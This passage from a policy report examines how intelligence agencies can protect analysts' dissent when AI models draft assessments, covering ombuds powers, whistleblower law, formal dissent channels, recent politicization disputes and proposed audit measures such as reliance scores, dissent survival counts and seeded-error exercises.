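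The analyst would normally start with the manager's own superior. If that fails, the analyst goes to the person the agency has designated, and then to ODNI. A complaint followed this path in 2020, when analysts alleged political interference in assessments of Russian and Chinese influence on American elections. Zulauf (2021), who handled it as the intelligence community's ombudsman, describes the case in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. All the analysts who spoke to him had first asked their managers for help, and almost all said they "got no satisfaction". They then went to their agencies' ombudsmen, and three of those ombudsmen came to Zulauf. He and his deputy read the published analysis, interviewed analysts and senior leaders, and compared officials' public statements with the written record.

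Their inquiry led to the top of ODNI. Zulauf told the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and the community's directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket, but Ratcliffe sent the report out unchanged. Although the process worked, it required what Zulauf calls moral courage from several people, and rules that depend on courage at every stage will often fail.

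The border complaint would run into other limits.

| Question | Present position | Effect on the border complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Does the complaint qualify? | The ombuds can examine problems of tradecraft, bias and politicization | Probably yes, as tradecraft, though the manager can call it ordinary editing |
| What can the ombuds see? | No explicit right to prompts, model versions or discarded drafts | The ombuds may see only the finished text and the "resolved" mark |
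| What can the ombuds order? | Nothing; the ombuds can recommend | The agency can leave the assessment as it is |
| How soon must an answer come? | No deadline in ICD 203 or in the CIA statute | The 60 days may run out first |

Zulauf accepts that leaders should edit products for tradecraft and substance, and defines politicization as changing analysis to fit a policy or a customer's preference. The border manager has no preference about the border and may sincerely trust the model. The complaint is that the manager never weighed the objection, which is a failure of method with no political motive. Jurisdiction over "problems of analytic tradecraft" can cover that complaint, but an ombuds trained only in politicization might look for a motive, find none and close the case.

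Without the model's records, the ombudsman can't easily tell whether a manager considered the intercept, because the model's rebuttal looks equally thoughtful either way.

### How consistently reviewers apply the standards

The ombuds may get different answers about whether the assessment met ICD 203 depending on the choice of reviewers. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) tested this with postgraduate students in London. The students scored reports on reasoning puzzles from 0 to 24, using a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale with eight criteria worth up to three points each.

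In the first experiment, 41 students scored 27 reports after about half an hour with the scale. Their agreement was 0.29 on a measure where 1 means perfect consistency. When the researchers gave extra weight to evidence and reasoning, agreement fell to zero. In the second experiment, 36 other students first worked in small groups for 45 minutes to agree on scores for a sample report, then scored other reports alone. Agreement rose to 0.61 on the ten reports that three people scored. The average gap between two people scoring the same report was 4.1 points, compared with 5.4 in the first experiment.

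Training probably helps, but this is weak evidence of how much. The margins of uncertainty around both figures include zero. Marcoci and colleagues also chose reports for the second experiment that had produced the least agreement in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without any training. ODNI's evaluators have far more experience than these students, but they also face messier material than self-contained puzzles.

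The experiments left out the seventh standard, on explaining changes in judgment, because the puzzles had no earlier assessments to compare. The results therefore don't directly show how consistently reviewers can apply the part of that standard that matters most to a dissenter, the duty to report significant differences.

An ombuds should have at least two trained reviewers score a disputed product separately, and should rely where possible on facts that need no rating, such as whether the manager opened the intercept, who wrote the rebuttal, and how many drafts the office generated. These facts are easier to establish than whether the argument was "good" or "fair".

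### Quiet reprisal

Dismissal and the loss of a security clearance are the most visible forms of reprisal. Zulauf lists others that are harder to prove: unfavourable assignments, fewer chances to travel and poor performance evaluations. AI tools make new forms possible because they record so much of what an analyst does.

In a hypothetical quarter, the border analyst finishes 48 products while colleagues average 60. The analyst overrides the model's key judgment in 12 of them, and colleagues do so in three. A manager who wanted to punish the analyst for complaining would only need to cite these figures, but a manager who bore no grudge and wanted a faster office might cite them too. The figures don't show that each override took an extra two hours to document, or that the product owner accepted five of the 12.

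Managers need some way to deal with algorithm aversion, as when an analyst rejects every draft out of dislike for the software. But a count of overrides can't distinguish a stubborn analyst from a perceptive one, so someone outside the analyst's chain of command should read a sample of the overrides and judge the reasons given. Ratings for AI proficiency, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now requires of its workforce, shouldn't be based on the share of drafts an analyst accepts, because that rewards deference. A fair measure is whether analysts can find a model's mistakes.

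In the 2022 law, Congress required each agency that does all-source analysis to report how compliance with the ICD 203 standards affected ratings, bonuses and promotions. Agencies could also report how AI use affects them.

### What whistleblower law protects

Staff of the CIA, ODNI and several other intelligence agencies fall outside the law that protects most federal whistleblowers. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids reprisals against them in personnel decisions for reporting what they reasonably believe is mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of federal law, rule or regulation. They must report it to a listed recipient, such as a supervisor in their chain of command, an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. A related provision covers reprisals through security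 clearances.

The list does not include analytic disagreement. The following reading of the statute is an interpretation, because the statute's application to AI-written drafts is untested.

| What the border analyst reports | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| "The draft is wrong, and an attack is likely" | None from the disagreement alone |
| "The office left a substantial difference out of the assessment" | Arguable, because the National Security Act requires products to include such differences |
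| "My manager deleted my recorded judgment" | Stronger, as a possible abuse of authority or breach of records rules |
| "My manager changed the judgment to please the White House" | Stronger, if the analyst reasonably believes it and tells a listed recipient |
| Any of these, with classified details, to a journalist | None |

The statute covers disclosures to employees whom the director or the agency's head has designated to receive them. An ombuds does not automatically have that designation, so an analyst would need to know whether the ombuds has it before saying anything. ICD 203 also makes an exception to the ombuds's confidentiality for violations of law. An analyst who alleges lawbreaking may therefore lose confidentiality, despite having a better legal claim to protection than one who describes only a disagreement, which stays confidential but has little legal protection.

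Enforcement is weak as well. An analyst who suffers reprisal can complain to an inspector general and then ask for review by a panel of inspectors general, which makes recommendations to the agency. The intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, convenes that panel. He was a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. An analyst complaining about ODNI's leadership might well be wary of that connection, though it does not show he would be unfair.

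### Two formal channels for disagreement

Other parts of the US government have formal procedures for disagreement. The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, to let employees send objections about foreign policy to senior officials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of civilian reactors, has a programme for "differing professional opinions" on technical and regulatory questions. The comparison below is based on the two agencies' long-published rules.

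| | Dissent Channel | Differing professional opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Who considers the objection | The Policy Planning Staff | A small panel, with one member drawn from names the employee suggests |
| Deadline | Acknowledgement in two working days; a reply normally in 30 to 60 working days | A target of about four months for a decision |
| Right to a reply | A substantive reply | A written decision with reasons, and an appeal |
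| Rule on retaliation | Forbidden, with discipline for offenders | Forbidden |

The deadlines are too slow for warnings about imminent events. On 13 July 2021, staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. Kabul fell on 15 August, but a reply at the early end of the normal range would have been due on 24 August. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the cable and responded to it. An urgent message can therefore move faster than the rules require, but that depended on who was reading. The nuclear commission's process can take much longer than its target. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an objection about earthquake risk in July 2013, and the commission's staff rejected his final appeal in September 2014.

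Both channels ban retaliation, but the risk remains. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent one of the first dissent messages in April 1971 to protest his government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration removed him from his post. In 2017, after about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against a ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries, the White House press secretary suggested that those who disagreed should leave. At the nuclear commission, some employees have reported lower ratings or exclusion from work after using the formal processes. These reports do not prove retaliation, but they will deter colleagues who hear of them.

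The nuclear model suits analysis better because it deals with technical judgment and its panel includes someone the dissenter trusts. For disputes over major estimates, an intelligence agency should copy the model's panel, written reasons and appeal. For a dispute over a 60-day warning, the agency needs an answer within days, which neither channel guarantees.

### Dismissals, retractions and the CIA survey

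The events of 2025 and 2026 involved political pressure rather than AI, and the published accounts do not describe anyone using a model's draft to silence an analyst. These events matter here because analysts decide whether to use a dissent channel partly by watching what happens to people who disagree.

The best-known case concerns a National Intelligence Council assessment that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's entry into the United States. The council produces joint assessments for the whole intelligence community, and this one undercut the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" it. Just Security reports that an April revision softened the language but kept the judgment. ODNI released that version in early May, and within days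 Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

ODNI has given more than one reason for the dismissals. Klepper (2025) reported in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* that, according to Gabbard's office, the two opposed President Trump. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*, officials said that whistleblowers had accused Collins of deliberately undermining Trump's agenda, and that placing the council directly within ODNI would prevent politicization. In an August 2025 fact sheet, ODNI said Gabbard had removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information. Leaking would be a legitimate ground for dismissal, but the public record does not establish whether they did it. Either way, analysts saw two senior colleagues lose their posts just after a judgment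 that the White House disliked became public.

The council lost more people in 2026. Curlee and Feinberg say that Pulte dismissed at least 21 of its career staff. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "hollowing out" of the council, but the newspaper's source said that across ODNI more officers had returned to their home agencies than had been fired. ODNI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

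The administration argues that it is removing bias from intelligence analysis. In February, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe, now its director, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised because they did not meet standards for tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and argued that its analysis was strong. The Council on Foreign Relations describes "dueling charges from both sides" that intelligence is politicized. Retractions can also unintentionally affect AI drafting. If the agency removes old products from the files its model searches, later drafts may shift even though no analyst has changed their mind.

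In July, Shane Harris of *The Atlantic* reported on the CIA ombudsman's latest survey. According to the passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had "gone up significantly" since Trump returned to office, and some respondents felt pressure to reach preferred outcomes. Harris acknowledges clear limits to the evidence: the CIA has not published the results, his sources were anonymous, the survey was voluntary, and he did not know how many people had answered. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) adds that respondents were particularly dispirited by Gabbard's decision to revoke the clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials.

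Curlee, who served on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump, draws the strongest conclusion in *What They Want to Hear* (2026), that firings and revoked clearances are teaching the intelligence community that "silence is the only job security". Jim Himes, a Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, made a similar claim to Reuters. He said there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial topics, and that a survey required by law showed the workforce felt political pressure in 2025. His party plans to investigate retaliatory firings and self-censorship. Himes wants to declassify more of the internal reporting, which would let outsiders test these claims.

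Distorted analysis predates 2025. The Intercept (2024) describes a 2015 survey at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, in which more than 65% of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. The causes they gave included editorial disagreement and conflict with existing analytic lines, as well as politics.

In ODNI's 2022 survey of the intelligence community, 18% of respondents said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year, and 83% said their agency encouraged people to raise concerns. Yet a third of those who had experienced it had not sought help. Only 63% of respondents knew what their own agency's ombuds did, and 59% knew about ODNI's. Among those who were less than satisfied with the President's Daily Brief, 24% blamed pressure to reach consensus, including the suppression of alternatives or dissent.

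These surveys used different questions and groups, so they can't show a trend. But the 2022 figures suggest that many analysts avoided the ombuds even in a calmer period, some because they had never heard of the office. Fear is now another reason for others to stay away.

### Questions about deference

None of the released questions in the 2022 survey mentions AI. An analyst who approved a model's judgment despite disagreeing with it might also answer "no" when asked about distortion, because nobody had distorted anything.

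Congress has provided a way to ask. Section 6305 of a law that the U.S. Congress (2025) passed in December 2025 provides for an annual survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence community. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* explains that, in the bill as it then stood, the head of each element would conduct the survey and send it to the intelligence committees. The following questions are proposals:

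1. In the past year, did you approve an AI-drafted key judgment that you would have written differently?
2. If so, was it because the draft persuaded you, because you lacked time, because you feared the consequences, or because you thought an objection would change nothing?
3. Has anyone told you to drop an objection because of what an AI system had written, without answering the objection?
4. Do you think that rejecting AI drafts would lower your performance rating?

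The second question matters most, because it separates analysts who changed their minds from those who stayed silent. The survey should leave out names and combine the results of small offices, or analysts who fear reprisal will give safe answers.

### Proposed powers

The following changes are also proposals. ODNI could make most of them by amending ICD 203, and an individual agency could adopt many of them for its own office.

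1. The ombuds may examine any complaint that someone used an AI system's output to close an analytic disagreement without answering it, whatever the motive.
2. The ombuds may obtain the prompts, model versions, discarded drafts and editing history directly from the system's records, without asking the analyst's manager.
3. The office must have access to at least one technical specialist who can rerun the model and who does not work for the team that bought or operates it.
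4. For a warning of war or a similar emergency, the ombuds must acknowledge a complaint within one working day and make a recommendation within three. The complaint does not delay the product.
5. A senior official outside the dispute must accept or reject each recommendation in writing. The ombuds reports rejected recommendations to the congressional intelligence committees.
6. If an analytic line moves after a model update, the ombuds must find out whether new evidence or the new version moved it.
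7. Managers may not use override counts, dissents, contacts with the ombuds, or the time these take as grounds for a lower rating or a worse assignment.
8. Agency heads must designate the ombuds to receive legally protected disclosures.
9. The director must give the intelligence committees 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an ombuds.

The sixth paragraph requires a controlled comparison. The specialist would give the old and new versions of the model the same 46 reports from the border case and run each version ten times, because a model's answers vary between runs. If the old version gives 25% to 35% and the new one gives 55% to 65%, the update changed the line. The new figure may be better, but the dissent clause would require a named person to defend it first. The ombuds should also choose a few lines that have not changed despite important new reporting, since the CIA's present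 monitoring duty would not cover them.

Greater powers could make the office less approachable. The standards that ODNI's ombuds follows include informality, and an analyst who wants only quiet advice may not want to start an investigation. The ombuds should therefore request logs only with the analyst's consent, except where the law requires otherwise. A request for one assessment's logs could also reveal who complained, so the ombuds could request logs for ten assessments, including several that nobody has questioned. To limit costs, smaller elements could share a technical specialist, which is more realistic than hiring technical staff for every office while ODNI is shrinking.

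The notice requirement and a recommendation can make it harder for a director to remove an ombuds, or for an agency to withhold a dissent, without Congress knowing. That helps only if Congress pays attention, because a determined director can still remove the ombuds and the agency can still refuse to publish the dissent.

In the border complaint, the logs might show that the manager never opened the intercept and spent two minutes on the objection, mostly waiting for the model's rebuttal. The ombuds could then recommend that the agency publish the analyst's dissent, without deciding whether an attack is likely. If the logs instead showed that the manager had read the intercept and written a reasoned answer, the complaint that the manager closed the disagreement without answering it would fail, even if the neighbour attacked the following week. The dissent rule might still entitle the analyst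 to a published dissent, even without any wrongdoing by the manager.

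## Checking whether dissent survives

An ombuds usually learns of a lost objection only when somebody complains. Analysts who drifted to the model's answer without noticing won't complain, and neither will officials who don't know that their summary left out a dissent. To find out how often dissent is lost, an agency needs someone outside the drafting offices to count the cases. None of the US rules described so far requires the counts below. The two basic scores come from research on human-AI decisions, and using them to audit dissent is a proposal.

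### Two scores for initial disagreements

The easiest figure to collect is how often analysts' final answers match the model's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. It is nearly useless here, because on easy questions a careful analyst and a good model will agree anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. They define two scores:

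- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases in which the AI was right and the person was first wrong, the share in which the person adopted the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

In a hypothetical office, analysts lock in a first judgment on 200 yes-or-no questions before seeing the model's draft. They disagree with the model on 50 of them.

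| | Model right | Analyst right |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 30 | 20 |
| Analyst switched to the model's answer | 27 | 15 |
| Analyst kept the first answer | 3 | 5 |
| Score | RAIR 27/30 = 90% | RSR 5/20 = 25% |

Fifteen correct minority views have disappeared, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would not notice. The analysts ended up right on 32 of the 50 disputed questions. They would have been right on 20 without the model, and the model alone was right on 30. Schemmer and colleagues say people have achieved appropriate reliance if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and this office meets that standard.

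Twenty cases are too few for a precise score. By a standard formula for small samples, 5 out of 20 gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 47%, so the office may be losing anywhere from a little over half to nearly nine in ten of its correct minority views. A rise to 45% the next year could easily be chance. The auditor would need about 72 such cases, or about 720 judgments at this office's rate, to reduce the margin to about ten points either way. Judgments about a single crisis also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

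### What the scores can hide

A high RSR may show only that people dislike changing their minds. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, first alone and then with an AI's advice. With plain advice, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%), so they hardly distinguished the two. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, a gap of 8.3 percentage points.

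An auditor should therefore compare the two switching rates directly. In the invented office they are 90% and 75%, and with so few cases that difference could also be due to chance.

A low RSR can be misread just as easily. If the analysts could not tell the 20 questions from the 30, the most accurate policy was to follow the model every time, which would have produced an RSR of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people's decisions with those a perfectly rational person would have made with the same information. It then splits the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases.

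Suppose that on 15 of the 50 disputed questions the analyst had read a report the model couldn't open, and was right on 12 of them. On the other 35 the analyst was right only eight times. A rational person would follow the analyst on the 15 and the model on the 35, and would be right 39 times. The office was right 32 times, seven fewer. It followed the model 42 times instead of 35. Even if it had chosen the best 42 cases for following the model, it would have averaged only about 34.8 right answers. About 4.2 of the seven missed answers therefore came from following the model too often, and 2.8 from following it in the wrong cases.

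The two problems have different remedies. If people misjudge how often the AI is right, Guo and colleagues suggest showing them its accuracy; if they fail to tell one case from another, the suggestions are better displays, better incentives or cognitive forcing. The border office might start by publishing the model's record on questions where the model lacked a relevant file. But the calculation takes a lot of information that an auditor will seldom have outside an exercise.

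Analysts who give probabilities can also move part of the way toward the model's answer. *Weight of advice*, a common measure of this, divides the distance a person moved by the distance between their first answer and the advice. The border analyst went from 65% to 60% after seeing the model's 30%, so the weight is 5/35, or 14%. A colleague who went from 65% to 50% would score 43%. A count of switches would miss this change because the colleague never adopted the model's answer, even though the office's judgments no longer include the word "likely".

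Researchers have not agreed on how to score this. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten mostly looked at whether people's final answers followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, whatever they had thought first. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so an intelligence office has no published score to treat as normal. Other researchers add RAIR and RSR together or take their ratio, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). An auditor should avoid the sum, because an office with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 25% would get the same total as one with the figures reversed, even though analysts in the first office give in to the AI too easily and those in the second rarely change their answers.

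RAIR and RSR also leave out the 150 questions on which analyst and model agreed from the start, so neither score reflects any mistakes they shared on those questions.

### Following a dissent to its reader

An analyst can stick to a dissenting judgment that readers never see, so the auditor also needs a *survival count*, which tracks each disagreement from the first judgment to the final reader. Suppose that in one year another invented office records 40 first judgments that differ enough from the model's draft to qualify for publication.

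| Stage | Still present | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Locked first judgment | 40 | |
| Published assessment | 24 | 16 |
| Summary the policymaker reads | 9 | 15 |

Fewer than a quarter of the dissents reach the policymaker. The two losses, 16 and 15, mean different things. Some of the 16 may be healthy. Perhaps in nine cases the analyst found new evidence in the draft and said so, in three the analyst trusted the model more, and in four the file gives no reason. The auditor should begin with those four. The 15 have no innocent explanation, because those analysts still disagreed and the product owner had already published their dissents, so the summarising tool needs to be fixed.

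The auditor should count a dissent as present only if the summary includes both its likelihood term and its main reason. "Some analysts take a different view" is not enough. If three officials receive three different summaries, the auditor should check each one, since a dissent may reach an adviser but not the adviser's boss.

The auditor should start from the list of published dissents and look for each one in the summaries, not read the summaries looking for faults. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, observes that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. If dissents are passed along as attached data with identifying codes, a program can do most of the searching.

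### Planting known errors

To calculate RAIR and RSR, the auditor has to know who was right, and in real work they often don't. A *seeded-error test* avoids this problem because the auditor puts known mistakes into drafts during an exercise and counts how many the analysts correct.

The closest published parallel comes from primary care, where doctors now edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising physicians 18 such drafts, four of which contained a serious error. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. The physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, yet 90% called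 the drafts trustworthy, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

People miss many errors in human writing too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the journal BMJ. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, so they also missed about two-thirds. The tasks are too different for the similar rates to mean much. Still, we cannot tell from Biro and colleagues' figures alone how many of the misses come from automation bias and how many from the ordinary difficulty of proofreading.

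*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a closer test, a trial with a comparison group. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors were offered unaltered suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped.

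The radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested did even worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, to establish the supposed AI's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. An agency's analysts will have seen many good drafts before a bad one arrives, so an exercise that opens with a bad draft would probably make them look better at catching errors than they are.

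### Running the exercise

An agency could run a seeded-error test as follows.

1. Use old questions that the participants did not work on. For a teaching exercise, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* chose papers from several years earlier so that trainee doctors were unlikely to have read them.
2. Plant different kinds of error, such as a misquoted report, an outdated fact, a missing intercept, and a likelihood that the evidence doesn't support. Keep a full list.
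3. Leave most drafts clean, and start with several good ones.
4. Give some analysts the same errors in drafts that a person wrote. The difference between the groups shows what the model adds to ordinary carelessness.
5. Record false alarms, meaning sound judgments that analysts changed. Someone who rewrites everything will catch every error.
6. Note whether each analyst who spotted an error also lodged an objection, and what the product owner did with it.
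7. Explain the errors to everyone the same day, and delete the seeded drafts from any system a model can search.

The sixth step makes the exercise a test of dissent rather than proofreading. If 14 of 20 analysts notice that the draft ignores the field hospitals but only six say so, teaching them to read more carefully will not help much.

Someone outside the office should run the exercise and hold the results. Tests at American airports show what can go wrong otherwise. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags and sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, found that airports sent in incomplete results from the projected images every year from 2009 to 2014. In 2015, TSA decided that earlier results from one of its covert programmes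 were unreliable because the pass rates probably overstated screeners' real performance. It then hired a contractor to validate the tests independently.

TSA later concluded, according to GAO's follow-up, that the projected images kept screeners alert but did not help it design training, because the software inserted them at random. An intelligence agency should choose its errors deliberately if it wants to learn which kinds its analysts miss. It should not plant them in real assessments, as TSA did with real bags. A screener who misses a projected gun lets nothing dangerous through, but a planted error that an office misses could reach a policymaker as fact.

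The auditor can run a similar test on summarising software without deceiving anyone. The auditor gives the software 100 exercise assessments, each with one known dissent, and counts how many dissents appear in the summaries with the right likelihood term. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Deceiving staff

A seeded-error test works only if analysts don't know which drafts contain errors, so it involves some deception. The agency can limit the deception by announcing that exercise drafts will sometimes contain planted errors, without saying which ones. The warning will make people more careful than usual, so the auditor should treat the result as close to the best the office can do.

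Analysts may resent being fooled, and a person who approved a bad draft in front of colleagues may stop trusting the tool, the managers, or both. Reporting results by group and explaining the test the same day limit the damage. Agencies can reasonably require staff to take part in training, but analysts should be able to exclude their own answers from the count. People whose old work the auditor alters also deserve a say. The researchers who planted errors in papers for trainee doctors first asked the papers' authors for permission.

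### Scoring dissents when the outcome is known

For questions that do resolve, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the border case, the office put the probability of an attack at 30% and the dissenter put it at 60%. If the neighbour attacks, the office scores 0.49 and the dissenter 0.16. If it does not, the office scores 0.09 and the dissenter 0.36.

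One outcome isn't enough to tell which of them judged better. Over many disputes with these same two estimates, the dissenter would have the better average only if more than 45% ended in an attack, because 45% is midway between the estimates. Nine attacks in 20 such disputes would be a tie.

An objection that is more often wrong than right can still warn the reader, so requiring dissenters to beat the main judgment is too harsh a test. The auditor should instead compare main judgments that drew a dissent with those that did not. Suppose the outcome that the main judgment called less likely occurs in five of 12 resolved cases with a dissent and eight of 100 without one. The dissents were then informative, even though the main judgment favored the correct outcome in most of the disputed cases.

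Many questions never get a clear answer, especially those about leaders' intentions. A useful warning can also earn the dissenter the worse score. This happens if a dissent warns of an attack, an official reads it and sends reinforcements, and the neighbour then calls off the attack. Some dissents, such as the State Department's on Iraq's nuclear programme, give no probability to score.

Vague wording makes the problem worse, so when analysts lock their first judgments, they should also write down what would count as an attack. Then nobody will argue afterwards about whether a raid by 30 soldiers qualifies. For questions without an outcome, two reviewers can separately judge which side made better use of the evidence available at the time, without knowing which side was the model's. The auditor should report how many disputes fell into each group, because "dissenters were right 60% of the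 time" means little if it covers only ten of 40 disputes.

### How people will game the figures

Setting a quota is a bad way for managers to get more dissent. An office that must produce one dissent for every 20 assessments will do so, but probably with trivial ones, such as whether a minor event is "likely" or "very likely". Targets for the reliance scores would be as bad, because analysts can reach an RSR of 100% by never changing their minds and a RAIR of 100% by always accepting the AI's judgment. Product owners can improve the survival count by pressing analysts to mark a dissent as "withdrawn", so the auditor should ask some of those analysts, in confidence, what happened.

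People are most likely to misread a fall in the number of published dissents. Suppose the office that published 24 dissents publishes 12 the next year. If its analysts recorded 20 substantial differences instead of 40, the same 60% were published, and the model may have improved. If they still recorded 40, only 30% were published, and something between the locked entry and the published page is stopping more of them.

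The reassuring explanation, that the model has improved, needs checking because analysts' first judgments can also converge on the model's when they have read its earlier drafts or suspect that a supervisor can see their entries. If analysts still catch planted errors at the old rate, they are probably disagreeing less because there is less to disagree with. If they catch fewer, they have become less watchful, whether or not the model has improved. The confidential ombuds survey can pick up fear of dissenting, which neither count shows.

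Any scores for individual analysts should stay in the auditor's files. A manager with a grudge could use them as seemingly objective evidence against an analyst, and they would be statistically worthless because each would rest on so few cases. If ten analysts share the hypothetical office's 20 correct initial disagreements, each has two on average, and an analyst with two can score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

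The auditor should therefore release reliance scores, weights of advice, seeded-error results and the accuracy of dissents only as totals for groups of at least ten analysts and 20 cases. Smaller offices can pool their results. The auditor should also avoid publishing overlapping totals, since anyone with totals for eleven analysts and for ten of those eleven can subtract to find the remaining analyst's result. Analysts may see their own results if they ask.

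Results for a summarising tool can be reported in any level of detail because they don't expose individuals. When the auditor finds a dissent missing from a summary, whoever issued the summary needs the specific case immediately to correct it. If one product owner's dissents keep disappearing, the auditor should take those cases to the ombuds rather than publish a ranking of product owners.

### The audit table

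| Measure | Data needed | Warning sign | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR: adopting the model's answer when it is right | Locked first judgments, final answers, known right answers | Analysts rarely switch even when the model is right | "A high score shows good judgment." Always giving in scores 100% |
| RSR: keeping a right answer when the model is wrong | The same | Most correct minority views vanish | "A high score shows skill at spotting errors." Never switching scores 100% |
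| Gap between the two switching rates | The same | Analysts switch equally often to right and wrong answers | Taking a gap from 20 or 30 cases as firm |
| Weight of advice | First, final and model probabilities | Many unexplained moves towards even odds | "Any movement is deference." The draft may have held new evidence |
| Survival count | First judgments, published texts, summaries as delivered | Dissents vanish with no reason on file, or between publication and summary | "Every lost dissent was suppressed." Some analysts change their minds for good reasons |
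| Seeded errors in drafts | Exercise drafts, a list of errors, clean and human-written comparisons | Analysts catch fewer errors in model drafts than in human ones, or notice errors and stay silent | Blaming the model for errors people miss in any text |
| Seeded dissents in summaries | Exercise assessments with known dissents | The tool drops a dissent or changes its likelihood term | Assuming that a pass still holds after a model update |
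| Outcomes with and without a dissent | Resolution criteria written in advance, outcomes, the share unresolved | Disputed judgments fail no more often than undisputed ones | "Dissenters were usually wrong, so dissent is useless" |
| Number of published dissents | Published texts, recorded first differences, survey answers | Published dissents fall while first differences do not | "Fewer dissents mean a better model", or "fewer dissents mean fear" |
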